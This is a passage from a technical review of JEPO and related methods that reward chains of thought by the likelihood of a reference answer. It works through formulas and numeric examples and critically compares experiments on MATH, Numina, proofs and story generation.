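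Anyone who implements JEPO from the preprint should know that it misprints this quantity in two places. In the passage on implementation, the formula adds up the probabilities of the individual tokens where it should have the probability of the whole sequence, which is their product. For a 300-token proof that sum is a number between 0 and 300, and its logarithm has little to do with how likely the proof is. The other misprint is in the evaluation metric, the proxy negative log-likelihood, where a second logarithm has slipped inside the average. Log-probabilities are negative, so the formula as printed asks for the logarithm of a negative number. The correct version is

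proxy NLL = −E[ log( (1/n) · Σᵢ π(a* | x, cᵢ) ) ]

with the average running over test prompts and over chains from the policy. The surrounding text in the preprint makes the intention clear in both cases, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the formulas correctly.

### Four chains for one proof

Suppose the reference answer is a 300-token proof and the policy writes four chains. The proof's log-probabilities given these chains are −330, −335, −341 and −338, so the group's score M is −331.38. The two versions of JEPO give the following values for each chain.

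| Chain | Log-probability of the proof | Average of the other three | Single-sample advantage | Log-mean-exp of the other three | Multi-sample advantage | Multi-sample weight in the supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −330 | −338.0 | +8.0 | −336.05 | +4.67 | 99.3% |
| 2 | −335 | −336.3 | +1.3 | −331.10 | −0.28 | 0.7% |
| 3 | −341 | −334.3 | −6.7 | −331.09 | −0.29 | under 0.01% |
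| 4 | −338 | −335.3 | −2.7 | −331.09 | −0.29 | 0.03% |

The single-sample version ranks the chains, pushing hard towards chain 1 and hard away from chain 3, with the other two in between. The multi-sample version only distinguishes chain 1 from the rest. Chain 2 makes the proof about 400 times as probable as chain 3 does, yet their advantages are almost the same because both add almost nothing to the average compared with chain 1. Removing either would leave the total probability almost unchanged but divide it by three instead of four, which gives an advantage of log(3/4), or about −0.29. No chain in a group of four can get a lower advantage, but there is no upper limit.

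Single-sample advantages add up to zero within each group, while the multi-sample ones here add up to +3.8. A positive sum is normal because a chain's advantage equals, on average, L⁽ⁿ⁾ − L⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, the amount by which the nth sample tightens the bound, which is never negative. The surplus adds some noise to the gradient but does not bias it.

In the supervised term, the single-sample version trains the model to write the proof after all four chains, including the worst. With enough of this training, the proof becomes likely whatever the chain contains, which is the less desirable of the two ways Jensen's bound can become tight. The multi-sample version trains the proof almost entirely after chain 1. This protects against learning to write good answers after bad reasoning, but the other three chains contribute almost nothing to the supervised term.

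The update concentrates on one chain because the answer is long. The 300 tokens have a geometric mean probability of 33.3% after chain 1 and 32.1% after chain 3, and this small difference compounds over the whole proof. By contrast, if four chains for the circle problem gave the short answer "33" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights in the supervised term would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and their multi-sample advantages would be spread evenly from +0.22 to −0.18. On long answers, multi-sample JEPO in effect trains on the best of the n chains. Whether this is desirable depends on whether a lead of about one percentage point per token reflects better reasoning or something incidental, such as using the same notation as the reference proof.

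The group score also makes large groups awkward to run, because the program needs all n log-probabilities before it can compute the weight of any chain. It must either hold n computations in memory or process each text twice. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used groups of up to 32 chains for their other rewards, but ran JEPO only with groups of four.

### From the gradient to a working algorithm

The update that Tang and colleagues actually use differs from the gradient of the bound in several ways:

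(1/n) · Σᵢ (Ãᵢ + Ãᵢ^format) · ∇ log π(cᵢ | x) + β_sup · ∇M − β · ∇KL(π, π_ref)

Ãᵢ is the advantage after rescaling, Ãᵢ^format comes from a penalty for badly formatted replies, β_sup sets the weight of the supervised term, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The chain term is an average here but a sum in the multi-sample gradient. Averaging makes the chain term n times smaller relative to the supervised term, but adjusting β_sup can offset this.

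**Format penalty.** If a reply lacks the phrase that introduces the answer, the program can't locate the end of the chain, so it leaves the reply out of the JEPO terms. These terms would therefore never teach the model to put the phrase back, so Tang and colleagues add a separate reward of −10 for a badly formatted reply and 0 for any other. Their 8-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions when sampling, and their 70-billion-parameter model became inconsistent after several passes over the data. They report that penalties smaller than 10 made training less stable, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. The formula suggests that the program divides the format advantages by their own standard deviation, and if it does, penalties of 1 and 10 give exactly the same update. Presumably the code rescales the penalty in some other way.

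JEPO uses the **whole-sequence log-probability**. Many training methods divide this by the sequence's length so that long texts don't dominate, but Tang and colleagues warn against doing so inside the log-mean-exp, and found that JEPO did not work well on proofs when they did. In the four-chain example, dividing by 300 changes the log-probabilities to −1.100, −1.117, −1.137 and −1.127, and chain 1's weight in the supervised term drops from 99.3% to 25.5%. The group score then no longer estimates the proof's likelihood, and it hardly distinguishes between the chains.

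Dividing by length has much less effect in the single-sample version. It shrinks all advantages for a prompt by the same factor, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that it only changes how the answers in the dataset are weighted. Tang and colleagues also found no significant difference when they divided the loss by the length of the text, rather than dividing the log-probability inside the logarithm.

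**Normalised and clipped advantages.** With a reward of 0 or 1, an advantage lies between −1 and +1. JEPO's advantages have no such limits, and a few long proofs with advantages in the tens could determine the whole update. Tang and colleagues therefore consider it especially important to divide by the standard deviation and clip, as in RLVR. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group of four and clipping turns the example's single-sample advantages into +1, +0.25, −1 and −0.49. The multi-sample advantages become +1 for the best chain and −0.13 for each of the other three, so the update strengthens the best chain and barely affects the others.

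Rescaling removes the information about how much the chains differ. If the four log-probabilities had been −330.00, −330.05, −330.11 and −330.08, the single-sample advantages would have been a hundred times smaller, but the same after normalisation. When a prompt's chains are all about equally useful, the update still pushes the policy just as strongly towards whichever one scored slightly higher.

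**Weight of the supervised term.** Setting β_sup = 1 follows from the bound. Tang and colleagues found that values between 0 and 0.01 tend to work for short answers, and values around 1 for the Numina data and for proofs. They speculate that a chain for a short problem usually contains the full solution, so there is little left to learn about writing the answer. A heavy supervised term then mostly teaches the model to memorise a* and produce it after any chain, good or bad. A chain for a proof tends to be an outline, and the supervised term can train the model to turn that outline into a proof. With β_sup below 1 and rescaled advantages, the update no longer follows the gradient of Jensen's bound. Tang and colleagues describe it as optimising a weighted bound, and compare it with the β-VAE, an image model whose training objective also puts an adjustable weight on one of the two terms of an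 ELBO.

**KL coefficient.** The KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.001, as in RLVR. The program can estimate the penalty's gradient from the chains it already has by treating −log(π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)) as a reward and applying the policy gradient to it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used 0.001 on their short-answer datasets but dropped the penalty from their main experiments on long answers.

### JEPO and exact-match reinforcement learning

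JEPO's two terms look less unusual next to a version of RLVR that also avoids sampling answers. With an exact-match reward, the average reward after a given chain cᵢ is the probability of the reference answer, pᵢ = π(a* | x, cᵢ), so there is no need to sample an answer and see whether it matches. Tang and colleagues put the probability in place of the sampled reward and obtain

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ (pᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇ log π(cᵢ | x) + ∇pᵢ ]

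where bᵢ is the average probability for the other n − 1 chains.

They prove that this estimate has the same expected value as the usual one and no more variance. The argument holds the chains fixed and averages the usual estimate over the answers that the model might write after them. The part with the reward involves only the answer a*, which occurs with probability pᵢ. It contributes pᵢ · ∇ log π(cᵢ | x) for the chain and pᵢ · ∇ log π(a* | x, cᵢ) for the answer, and the latter is ∇pᵢ. In the part with the baseline, the answer's own gradient averages to zero, and the rewards of the other replies average to bᵢ. The result is exactly the new estimate. The variance of any quantity is the variance of such an average plus whatever variation the averaging removed, so

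Var(usual) = Var(new) + E[ ‖usual − new‖² ]

and the last term can't be negative.

In the earlier example of two equally likely chains, with answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001, replacing a sampled 0-or-1 reward with the probability itself reduces the variance from 0.160 to 0.040. The remaining variance comes entirely from the difference between the chains. The three quarters that were removed came from chance in sampling the answer.

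Single-sample JEPO replaces pᵢ with log pᵢ in both terms. For the multi-sample version the relation is more precise, because its advantage can be rewritten as

M − ṽᵢ = log( 1 + (pᵢ − bᵢ) / (n · bᵢ) )

The numerator is the exact-match advantage from above, and JEPO divides it by the probability that the other chains give to the answer. Its supervised term is the average of ∇pᵢ divided by the average of pᵢ. In the four-chain example, every pᵢ is 10⁻¹⁴³ or smaller, so exact-match reinforcement learning has no usable gradient, but JEPO's ratios are still of ordinary size. Chain 1 makes the proof about 423 times as probable as the other three do on average, so its entry in the table is log(1 + 422/4) = +4.67.

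Tang and colleagues take the resemblance between the two estimates as a sign that JEPO has built-in variance reduction. JEPO avoids the noise from sampling answers, but their theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how noisy its updates are. The theorem compares two estimates of the same gradient, and because of the logarithm, JEPO estimates the gradient of a different objective.

### Why a lenient matcher does not fit in

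The reward in this comparison accepts only the exact string a*. Practical RLVR is more generous, and a SymPy-based matcher would give credit for "33", "33.0" and "66/2" alike. To do the same, JEPO would need the total probability of every answer that the matcher accepts:

π(𝒜 | x, c) = Σ π(a | x, c), summed over all a in 𝒜 = { a : match(a, a*) = 1 }

RLVR never has to list this set, because the model writes one answer and the matcher accepts or rejects it. JEPO would need the accepted answers themselves, but the matcher can only test answers, not produce them. Even the number 33 has infinitely many equivalent expressions. One could include a few common variants, but each would need its own forward pass after each chain, and their total probability would still fall short of the true value. Sampling answers and counting how many pass would work in principle, but it would bring back the noise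 that JEPO avoids, and if no answer in a group passed, the result would be the logarithm of zero.

As a result, JEPO can give the worse chain a higher score. Suppose that after one chain the model writes "33" with probability 0.3 and "c = 33" with probability 0.6, and that after another it writes "33" with probability 0.5 and a wrong answer otherwise. The first chain leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 50%. If the reference answer is "33", JEPO scores the first chain at log 0.3 = −1.20 and the second at log 0.5 = −0.69, and trains the policy towards the second.

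Tang and colleagues accept that RLVR has the advantage when a good matcher exists, and recommend JEPO for data without one, such as proofs.

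## What the JEPO experiments found on short answers, mixed answers and proofs

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three datasets: MATH (verifiable), Numina (semi-verifiable) and Numina-proof (unverifiable). On MATH and Numina, they compared JEPO with RLVR, which used SymPy for its reward. On Numina-proof, where RLVR has no reward, they compared JEPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The JEPO experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Every method used the same settings, including a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers found this rate by starting lower and doubling it for as long as training sped up without getting worse. To measure accuracy, they sampled answers at temperature 1, as in training. Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, is more common, and the difference matters for the results on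 short answers.

### MATH: short answers with a good checker

For MATH, Tang and colleagues used 7,500 training problems and 2,500 test problems. They first fine-tuned the model on the training set as a warm-up, so its accuracy started out higher on that set than on the test set. RLVR had an advantage in this experiment because SymPy computed both its reward and the final score. JEPO had no access to SymPy and in effect trained towards the exact string in the dataset.

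On the training problems, RLVR earned the most reward for a given distance from the reference model, followed by multi-sample JEPO and then single-sample JEPO. On the test problems, multi-sample JEPO did about as well as RLVR. Tang and colleagues suspect that RLVR overfitted the training prompts, which is plausible after a warm-up on the same 7,500 problems, but they did not test this.

The JEPO graphs plot accuracy against the KL divergence from the reference model, which serves as a measure of how much optimisation a method has used. They show how much accuracy a method gains per unit of divergence, but not how much computing time it took.

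At 70B, the two methods followed nearly the same curve. With roughly equal compute, JEPO got further along it and reached about 70% accuracy on the test set, modestly ahead of RLVR. RLVR might have reached the same accuracy with more updates. A lead of only a point or two would also mean little, since an accuracy of 70% on 2,500 problems has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The experiment supports the claim that JEPO can match RLVR on MATH without a checker, but not that it does better.

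Three further experiments varied the settings:

- **Number of chains.** With 1, 2, 4 and 8 chains per prompt, the multi-sample version earned more training reward at the same KL divergence as the number rose. A larger group tightens the bound, but it also gives each update more chains to learn from, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects. The earlier comparison is more informative because both versions used four chains, and the multi-sample version still did better. Its bound also tracked the SymPy reward more closely during training.
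- **KL coefficient.** Tang and colleagues tried β = 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with single-sample JEPO and RLVR. A stronger penalty gave more reward per unit of drift, but it also kept the policy closer to the reference model, so it improved less in a fixed number of steps.
- **Weight of the supervised term.** With high values of β_sup, the model overfitted the training set more severely than under RLVR.

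### The same comparison with smaller models

Kwiatkowski and colleagues independently tested JEPO on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used MATH and DeepScaleR, a larger collection of mathematics problems with short answers, and measured accuracy with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with four chains per prompt. "Log-prob" is their version of the single-sample method.

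| Model and dataset | RLVR, greedy | JEPO, greedy | Log-prob, greedy | RLVR, sampled | JEPO, sampled | Log-prob, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.1 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 53.2 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 50.3 | 42.6 | 36.4 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 26.2 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 31.6 | 27.1 | 22.3 |

JEPO scores within about two points of RLVR with greedy decoding, but 2 to 8 points below it with sampling. The multi-sample version beats the single-sample one by 3.5 to 6 points with sampling, but with greedy decoding its advantage is small and inconsistent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the extra complexity of the multi-sample version was not justified in their setting. They also think sampling at temperature 1 explains why the single-sample version did poorly on MATH in the original experiments.

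A logarithmic reward leads to different answer probabilities than a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that after a certain kind of chain, one answer is right 70% of the time and another is right the other 30%. The expected log-likelihood is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Greedy decoding then picks the first answer and is right 70% of the time, but sampling is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy always gives the first answer, so both decoding methods are right 70% of the time.

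The two studies' results still conflict, because Tang and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1 and found no gap between multi-sample JEPO and RLVR. One possible reason is the supervised term, which trains the model to spread its probability over plausible answers. Tang and colleagues preferred to give this term little or no weight on short answers, whereas the loss that Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive gives it full weight. The studies also differ in model size, warm-up and checker, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues required an exact match. No experiment has isolated any of these differences, so the result on MATH may depend on keeping β_sup low.

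### Numina: a checker for part of the data

In the second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on 90% of the roughly 22,000 Numina examples and tested on the other 10%. They considered the problems harder than those in MATH and used only the 70B model, without a warm-up. SymPy can't check at least 40% of the examples, so the model could learn little or nothing from those with RLVR, whereas JEPO could use every example.

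The same limitation affects evaluation, since SymPy also rejects correct answers in the test set. Tang and colleagues therefore reported a combined score alongside the plain SymPy score:

r_combined = r_SymPy + r_judge · 1[r_SymPy = 0]

The last factor is 1 if SymPy rejects the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that SymPy accepts therefore scores 1. For any other answer, a 70B Llama model judges five times whether it is correct, and the majority verdict determines the score. Tang and colleagues used this score only for evaluation.

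The judge checks only the answers that SymPy rejects, so it can raise the score but never lower it. It can correct SymPy's false negatives but not its false positives, and it adds some false positives of its own. Taking the majority of five votes reduces random errors. If each vote were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the judge misreads the same notation in the same way every time. Tang and colleagues found that the judge made up for SymPy's rigidity reasonably well and that measured accuracy rose by about 25% compared with SymPy alone, but they don't report how often the judge agreed with human graders.

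The JEPO experiments also tested a hybrid of JEPO and RLVR. The program samples four replies to each prompt and scores them with SymPy. If SymPy marks at least one correct, the program applies the RLVR update; otherwise, it applies the JEPO update. Nobody has to sort the data in advance, and JEPO covers the prompts where every reply scores 0 and RLVR would learn nothing. The rule does not help when SymPy accepts one correct reply but rejects another that is written differently, because RLVR then trains against the rejected reply.

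On the SymPy score, RLVR and the hybrid improved at about the same rate, slightly faster than JEPO. On the combined score, JEPO and the hybrid improved faster than RLVR and ended slightly higher, especially on the roughly 40% of test problems that SymPy can't verify.

RLVR also improved accuracy on the problems that SymPy can't verify, although training gave hardly any reward for them. Much of what the model learned from checkable problems evidently carried over. JEPO's benefit is only what it adds to this transfer, which was small on Numina. The subset has only about 900 test problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The comparison may also be biased in JEPO's favour, because JEPO trains the model to write answers in the same form as the reference, and a judge may accept these more readily than equivalent answers in another form.

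Tang and colleagues also used all of the data by fine-tuning the model on the worked solutions that come with the Numina problems. Accuracy fell at first, which they attributed to the model having to unlearn the step-by-step format from its earlier training. It then rose, but stayed below the accuracy of the reinforcement learning runs, in which the model learned from its own chains of thought rather than the dataset's.

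### Higher accuracy without higher likelihood

Tang and colleagues also measured the proxy NLL of the Numina test answers, using four chains per prompt. It fell under JEPO, as expected, since JEPO trains on the same quantity. It did not fall under RLVR, even though accuracy rose. The hybrid's result was in between.

They explain this by noting that a correct answer can be written in many ways. RLVR raises the total probability of all the answers that SymPy accepts, but NLL measures the probability of only the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2", and the model writes "1/2" with probability 0.3 and "0.5" with probability 0.1 before training, then with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7 after training. Accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, but NLL also rises, from 1.20 to 1.61, and a higher NLL is worse.

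This can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing can happen when only the exact string counts. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, RLVR with exact matching raised Qwen's greedy accuracy on DeepScaleR from 14% to 38%, while the average log-probability per answer token fell from −2.57 to −2.63. They point out that training on success rates barely rewards raising a correct answer's probability from 0 to 0.01, so the model can become very confident in wrong answers. For example, if a model goes from a probability of 0.3 on each of two reference answers to 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, its average success rate rises from 30% to 50%, but its average NLL also rises, from 1.20 to 2.31. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, RLVR raised the log-probability of the reference answers, but by less than JEPO.

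### Numina-proof: no checker at all

The third experiment used proofs, the kind of data JEPO was designed for. Tang and colleagues removed headings, labels and similar clutter from the proofs with simple text rules, and again kept 10% for testing. The SFT baseline learned to write the proof directly after the problem. Both methods started from the released Llama models, which were already instruction-tuned.

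The test NLL dropped sharply at the start of every run, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the models learning the answer format. They compared the methods only after this phase. At both 8B and 70B, JEPO had a lower test NLL than SFT after the same number of epochs, and its NLL levelled off at a lower value.

They then varied the weight of the supervised term, β_sup, in the 70B model. When they reduced it to 0.01, the test NLL fell much more slowly. When they removed the term, the NLL also seemed to level off at a worse value. Without the term, only the policy gradient on the chains remains, which is close to VR-CLI, a method other researchers developed for writing stories. So for proofs, the model had to learn both to produce better chains and to write the proof after them.

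The ablation shows that the supervised term is necessary, but not that training the chains is. A run that kept the supervised term and removed the policy gradient would test this, because the model would learn to write proofs after chains it was not trained to improve. Tang and colleagues do not report such a run, so part of JEPO's advantage over SFT could come from the variety of its chains. JEPO places each proof after new chains in every epoch, which might delay overfitting even if the chains contained no useful reasoning.

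The comparison by epochs also favors JEPO, because an epoch of JEPO takes much more computation than an epoch of SFT. For a problem of 100 tokens, a chain of 300 and a proof of 300, SFT processes 400 tokens per epoch. With JEPO, the model first writes four chains, a total of 1,200 tokens generated one at a time, and then processes four texts of 700 tokens each, or 2,800 in total. In this example, JEPO does seven times as much training computation per epoch as SFT, not counting the sampling or the KL penalty.

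SFT's lower final value is harder to attribute to compute, since it had already levelled off and more epochs would not help. But SFT may not have been at its best, because Tang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and do not report tuning it separately for SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a rate 25 times as high and found that JEPO only matched SFT on proofs, though they also used smaller models and about a tenth of the training.

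The comparison is biased against JEPO in one respect. SFT's NLL is exact, because there is no chain to average over, while the four-chain estimate tends to overstate JEPO's. This difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking, as it did for Llama on DeepScaleR in the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. With one chain per problem, JEPO's average log-probability per token was −1.73, worse than SFT's −1.01. With 32 chains, it was −0.85, better than SFT's. Those answers were short, and the effect may differ in size on proofs, but its direction is the same. JEPO's true advantage in likelihood on Numina-proof is therefore probably at least as large as the measured one.

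### Likelihood as evidence about proofs

Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs, so their experiments don't show whether the model trained with JEPO writes better ones. Their only evidence on proofs is NLL. The abstract of the published version could give a different impression, because in it they mention Numina and Numina-proof together and report improvements in both "soft-match based evaluations" and test likelihood. The soft match is the combined score, which they used only on Numina.

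In the NLL calculation, the model always continues from the reference text, but when it writes its own proof, it must continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

NLL also gives every token the same weight, whether it carries the argument or only the style. Suppose the log-probability of a 300-token proof rises by 15. The model may have picked up the dataset's notation and stock phrases, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.05. Or it may have improved at only ten tokens, the ones that name the right lemma or substitution, with the probability of each rising from 11% to 50%. Only the second change would be a real gain in mathematical ability, but both lower the NLL by the same amount.

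On short answers, where accuracy is easy to measure, the log-probability of the reference answers and accuracy can move in opposite directions. SFT without a chain of thought raised the log-probability and lowered greedy accuracy in all four combinations that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested. For Llama on MATH, the average log-probability per token rose from −4.21 to −0.96, while accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.4%. The model had learned what answers in the dataset look like without learning how to find them. Together with the RLVR result on Numina, this means that a higher log-probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for more correct answers.

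JEPO improved both accuracy and NLL on Numina, which is some reason to expect the same on proofs. But a proof of several paragraphs leaves much more room for style than a short answer does. Grading would have been a better test than likelihood, and it was feasible because comparing finished models takes far fewer gradings than a training run. Mathematicians could have graded a few hundred proofs from the JEPO and SFT models without knowing which model wrote each one.

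## Other ways to use the probability of a reference answer as a reward

JEPO rewards a chain of thought with the log-probability of the reference answer given that chain. Several other methods use the same forward pass to get a probability pₜ for each of the answer's T tokens, but they combine these probabilities differently. How they are combined can determine whether the model learns anything when the answer is a proof, though it matters little for an answer such as "33".

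### The probability of the whole answer

The simplest reward is the probability itself:

R = π(a* | x, c) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built VeriFree on this reward to extend RLVR to subjects such as chemistry, law and business, where rules for matching answers are hard to write. VeriFree uses the update that Tang and colleagues derived for exact-match reinforcement learning.

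VeriFree's supervised term is ∇R, which equals R · ∇ log π(a* | x, c), so it weights each chain by its reward, whereas single-sample JEPO weights all chains equally. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this equal weighting teaches the model to disregard its own reasoning. In their example, a chain ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. VeriFree hardly trains the model to write "6" after this chain, because "6" is improbable there, but single-sample JEPO gives the chain the same weight as any other. The objection applies less to multi-sample JEPO.

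The training data for VeriFree came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects. It included only questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, and about 61,000 remained after a larger model filtered out poor examples. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject categories, VeriFree raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%. VeriFree does not use a separate verifier model. Training with one, which judged whether two answers were equivalent, gave 65.9%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

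Zhou and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the method loses by accepting only one form of each answer. When they added other correct forms to a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved slightly. The loss is probably small because a short mathematical answer has only a few common forms, whereas a proof can be written in many ways.

### Why long answers need the logarithm

Suppose that after one chain the model predicts a 300-token proof with an average log-probability of −1.11 per token, or a probability of about 33% for a typical token. The total log-probability is −333, so the proof has a probability of e⁻³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. A better chain raises the average to −1.09, which makes the proof about 400 times as probable. The table shows how this improvement changes four rewards.

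| Reward | First chain | Better chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, π(a* \| x, c) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁴³ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁴³ |
| Log-probability | −333 | −327 | 6 |
| Log-probability divided by T | −1.11 | −1.09 | 0.02 |
| T-th root of the probability | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.007 |

If the reward is the raw probability, the better chain's reward is higher by only about 10⁻¹⁴², so it barely pushes the policy towards that chain. The supervised term has a similarly tiny weight. A short answer with a probability of 0.3 in the same batch would count more than 10¹⁴¹ times as much. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the same improvement gives a difference of 6.

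Even a stronger model that gave every token of the proof a probability of 90% would give the whole proof a probability of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A six-token answer would have a probability of 0.53 at 90% per token, and 0.0013 at 33%. VeriFree's limit on answer length therefore keeps its rewards in a usable range, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to improve data quality and reduce the dataset's size.

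Length normalisation, the division by T in the third row, only changes how much each prompt counts. Raising the log-probability by 0.02 per token adds 6 to the total for a 300-token proof but only 0.06 for a three-token answer, so without normalisation the long answers dominate training. With normalisation, both improvements count as 0.02. Normalisation makes no difference in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for its prompt, because that division cancels any factor that is constant for a prompt, including 1/T.

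Normalisation matters more for a raw probability. The T-th root in the last row is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the answer gets longer. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, which is 3.03 for the first chain and 2.97 for the better one. A perplexity of 3 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

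### Averaging over tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid the vanishing product by taking the ordinary mean of the token probabilities:

r = (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ

RLPR, which is meant to handle free-form answers of any length, uses the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens as the reward, because a single unexpected token, such as a synonym, can make the product of those probabilities very small. In the paper's example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one chain of thought and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product is five times as large after the second chain, while the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

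The drawback of this robustness is that the mean can rank chains differently from the likelihood. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after one chain and 0.95 and 0.1 after another, the second chain has the higher mean (0.525 against 0.5) but makes the whole answer less than half as probable. The mean also rises only slightly when an unlikely token becomes several times more probable. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the mean as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.54, although the first change makes the whole answer five times as probable and the second makes it only 8% more probable.

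From r, RLPR subtracts r′, the same mean when the model answers without reasoning, and clips the result:

r̂ = clip(r − r′, 0, 1)

Because r′ is the same for every chain written for a prompt, a group baseline would cancel it without clipping. It affects training only through the clipping, which gives zero reward to any chain that makes the answer harder to predict than it would be with no chain. RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards vary little from chain to chain.

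RLPR's update multiplies r̂ by ∇ log π for the whole reply, including the answer that the model wrote itself, and has no supervised term for the reference answer. Yu and colleagues present this as the gradient of the average reward, but the formula leaves out the reward's own dependence on the model's parameters. The update can also reinforce a wrong answer when the reasoning before it made the reference answer likely.

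Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions from WebInstruct, and its average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. RLVR with rule-based matching reached 52.6%, and their rerun of VeriFree reached 49.4%. When they used the sequence likelihood instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before training. It is unclear how this variant computed the likelihood. Their formula takes the T-th root of the product of token probabilities, but their explanation, that a tenfold change in one token's probability changes the reward tenfold, is true only without the root.

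RLPR also checks its reward against human judgement. Annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions as correct or incorrect, and each reward was scored on how reliably it ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rule-based matching scored 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69, and the mean probability did at least 20% better than the verifier. Although RLPR sets no limit on the length of the reference answer, its benchmarks mostly ask for a letter, a number or a short expression, so these results give little evidence about how well the reward would work on proofs.

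### Ranking chains by perplexity

*NOVER* (2025) aims at any task for which example answers exist, including stories and translation. Its method, also called NOVER, starts from the perplexity of the reference answer and adds a factor for the length of the chain, |c|:

P = exp( −log π(a* | x, c) / (T · N) ), with N = 1 + log |c|

The paper describes N as a correction for length bias, but the formula as printed favours long chains. Suppose a 300-token proof has an average log-probability of −1.11 per token after a 100-token chain and −1.32 after a 300-token chain. The longer chain gets the lower (better) value of P, although the proof is about 10²⁷ times less probable after it.

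NOVER then ranks the chains in each group by P, ignoring the size of the differences. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, only the chain with the lowest P gets a reward of 1. For open-ended tasks, every chain gets a reward based on its rank. Each chain also gets an efficiency reward equal to the share of the other chains that are both longer and worse. Both rewards count only if the reply has the right format.

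Without the efficiency reward, training sometimes failed, with the chains either becoming long and garbled or shrinking to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. *NOVER* attributes both failures to a mismatch between the changing policy and the model that computes the perplexity. To fix this, it computes the perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the policy and also uses the efficiency reward. The length factor N may have contributed to the long, garbled chains.

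The reference answers are more varied than VeriFree's. The researchers filtered one dataset, Natural Reasoning, to remove answers that were only a number, a word or a single sentence, and say they did the same with WebInstruct. However, they list 231,833 WebInstruct examples after filtering, the same number Yu and colleagues give for the unfiltered collection, so many short answers probably remained. The longest references were complete stories, for which the model could write up to 2,048 tokens.

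Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% over seven datasets after NOVER training, compared with 38.9% after SFT on the same data and 31.1% before training. A language model graded the open-ended answers. On the stories, NOVER scored 50.8% and SFT 37.9%, but the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.7%. SFT did better than NOVER on a dataset that includes questions with a false premise, which the model should decline to answer. The untrained model rarely declined them, so NOVER had few good examples to reinforce.

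In one variation, a story takes the place of the chain of thought, and an assessment of the story takes the place of the answer. The model writes the story and then assesses it against a list of criteria. The criteria supply the reference for the assessment, so training needs no example stories. The score on the story dataset rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human readers who compared 100 examples also preferred these stories on every criterion.

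### Planning the next chapter of a book

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses by far the longest reference answers, each a chapter of 200 to 5,000 words from a published book. The policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, the previous chapter, a short synopsis of the next chapter, and notes on the three main characters. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the policy from before training then writes the chapter from the plan.

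Their reward, VR-CLI, measures how much the plan lowers the frozen model's perplexity (PPL) on the real chapter, in per cent:

I = 100 · ( 1 − PPL(a* | x, plan) / PPL(a* | x) )

Reducing perplexity by 2% or more earns the full reward of 1. Reductions from 1% to 2% earn 0.9, those from 0.05% to 1% earn 0.5, and anything smaller earns nothing. Perplexity is a per-token average, so small reductions add up over a long text. For a 2,000-token chapter, a 2% reduction adds about 40 to the log-probability, which makes the chapter more than 10¹⁷ times as probable. Before training, the plans made the chapters slightly harder to predict on average.

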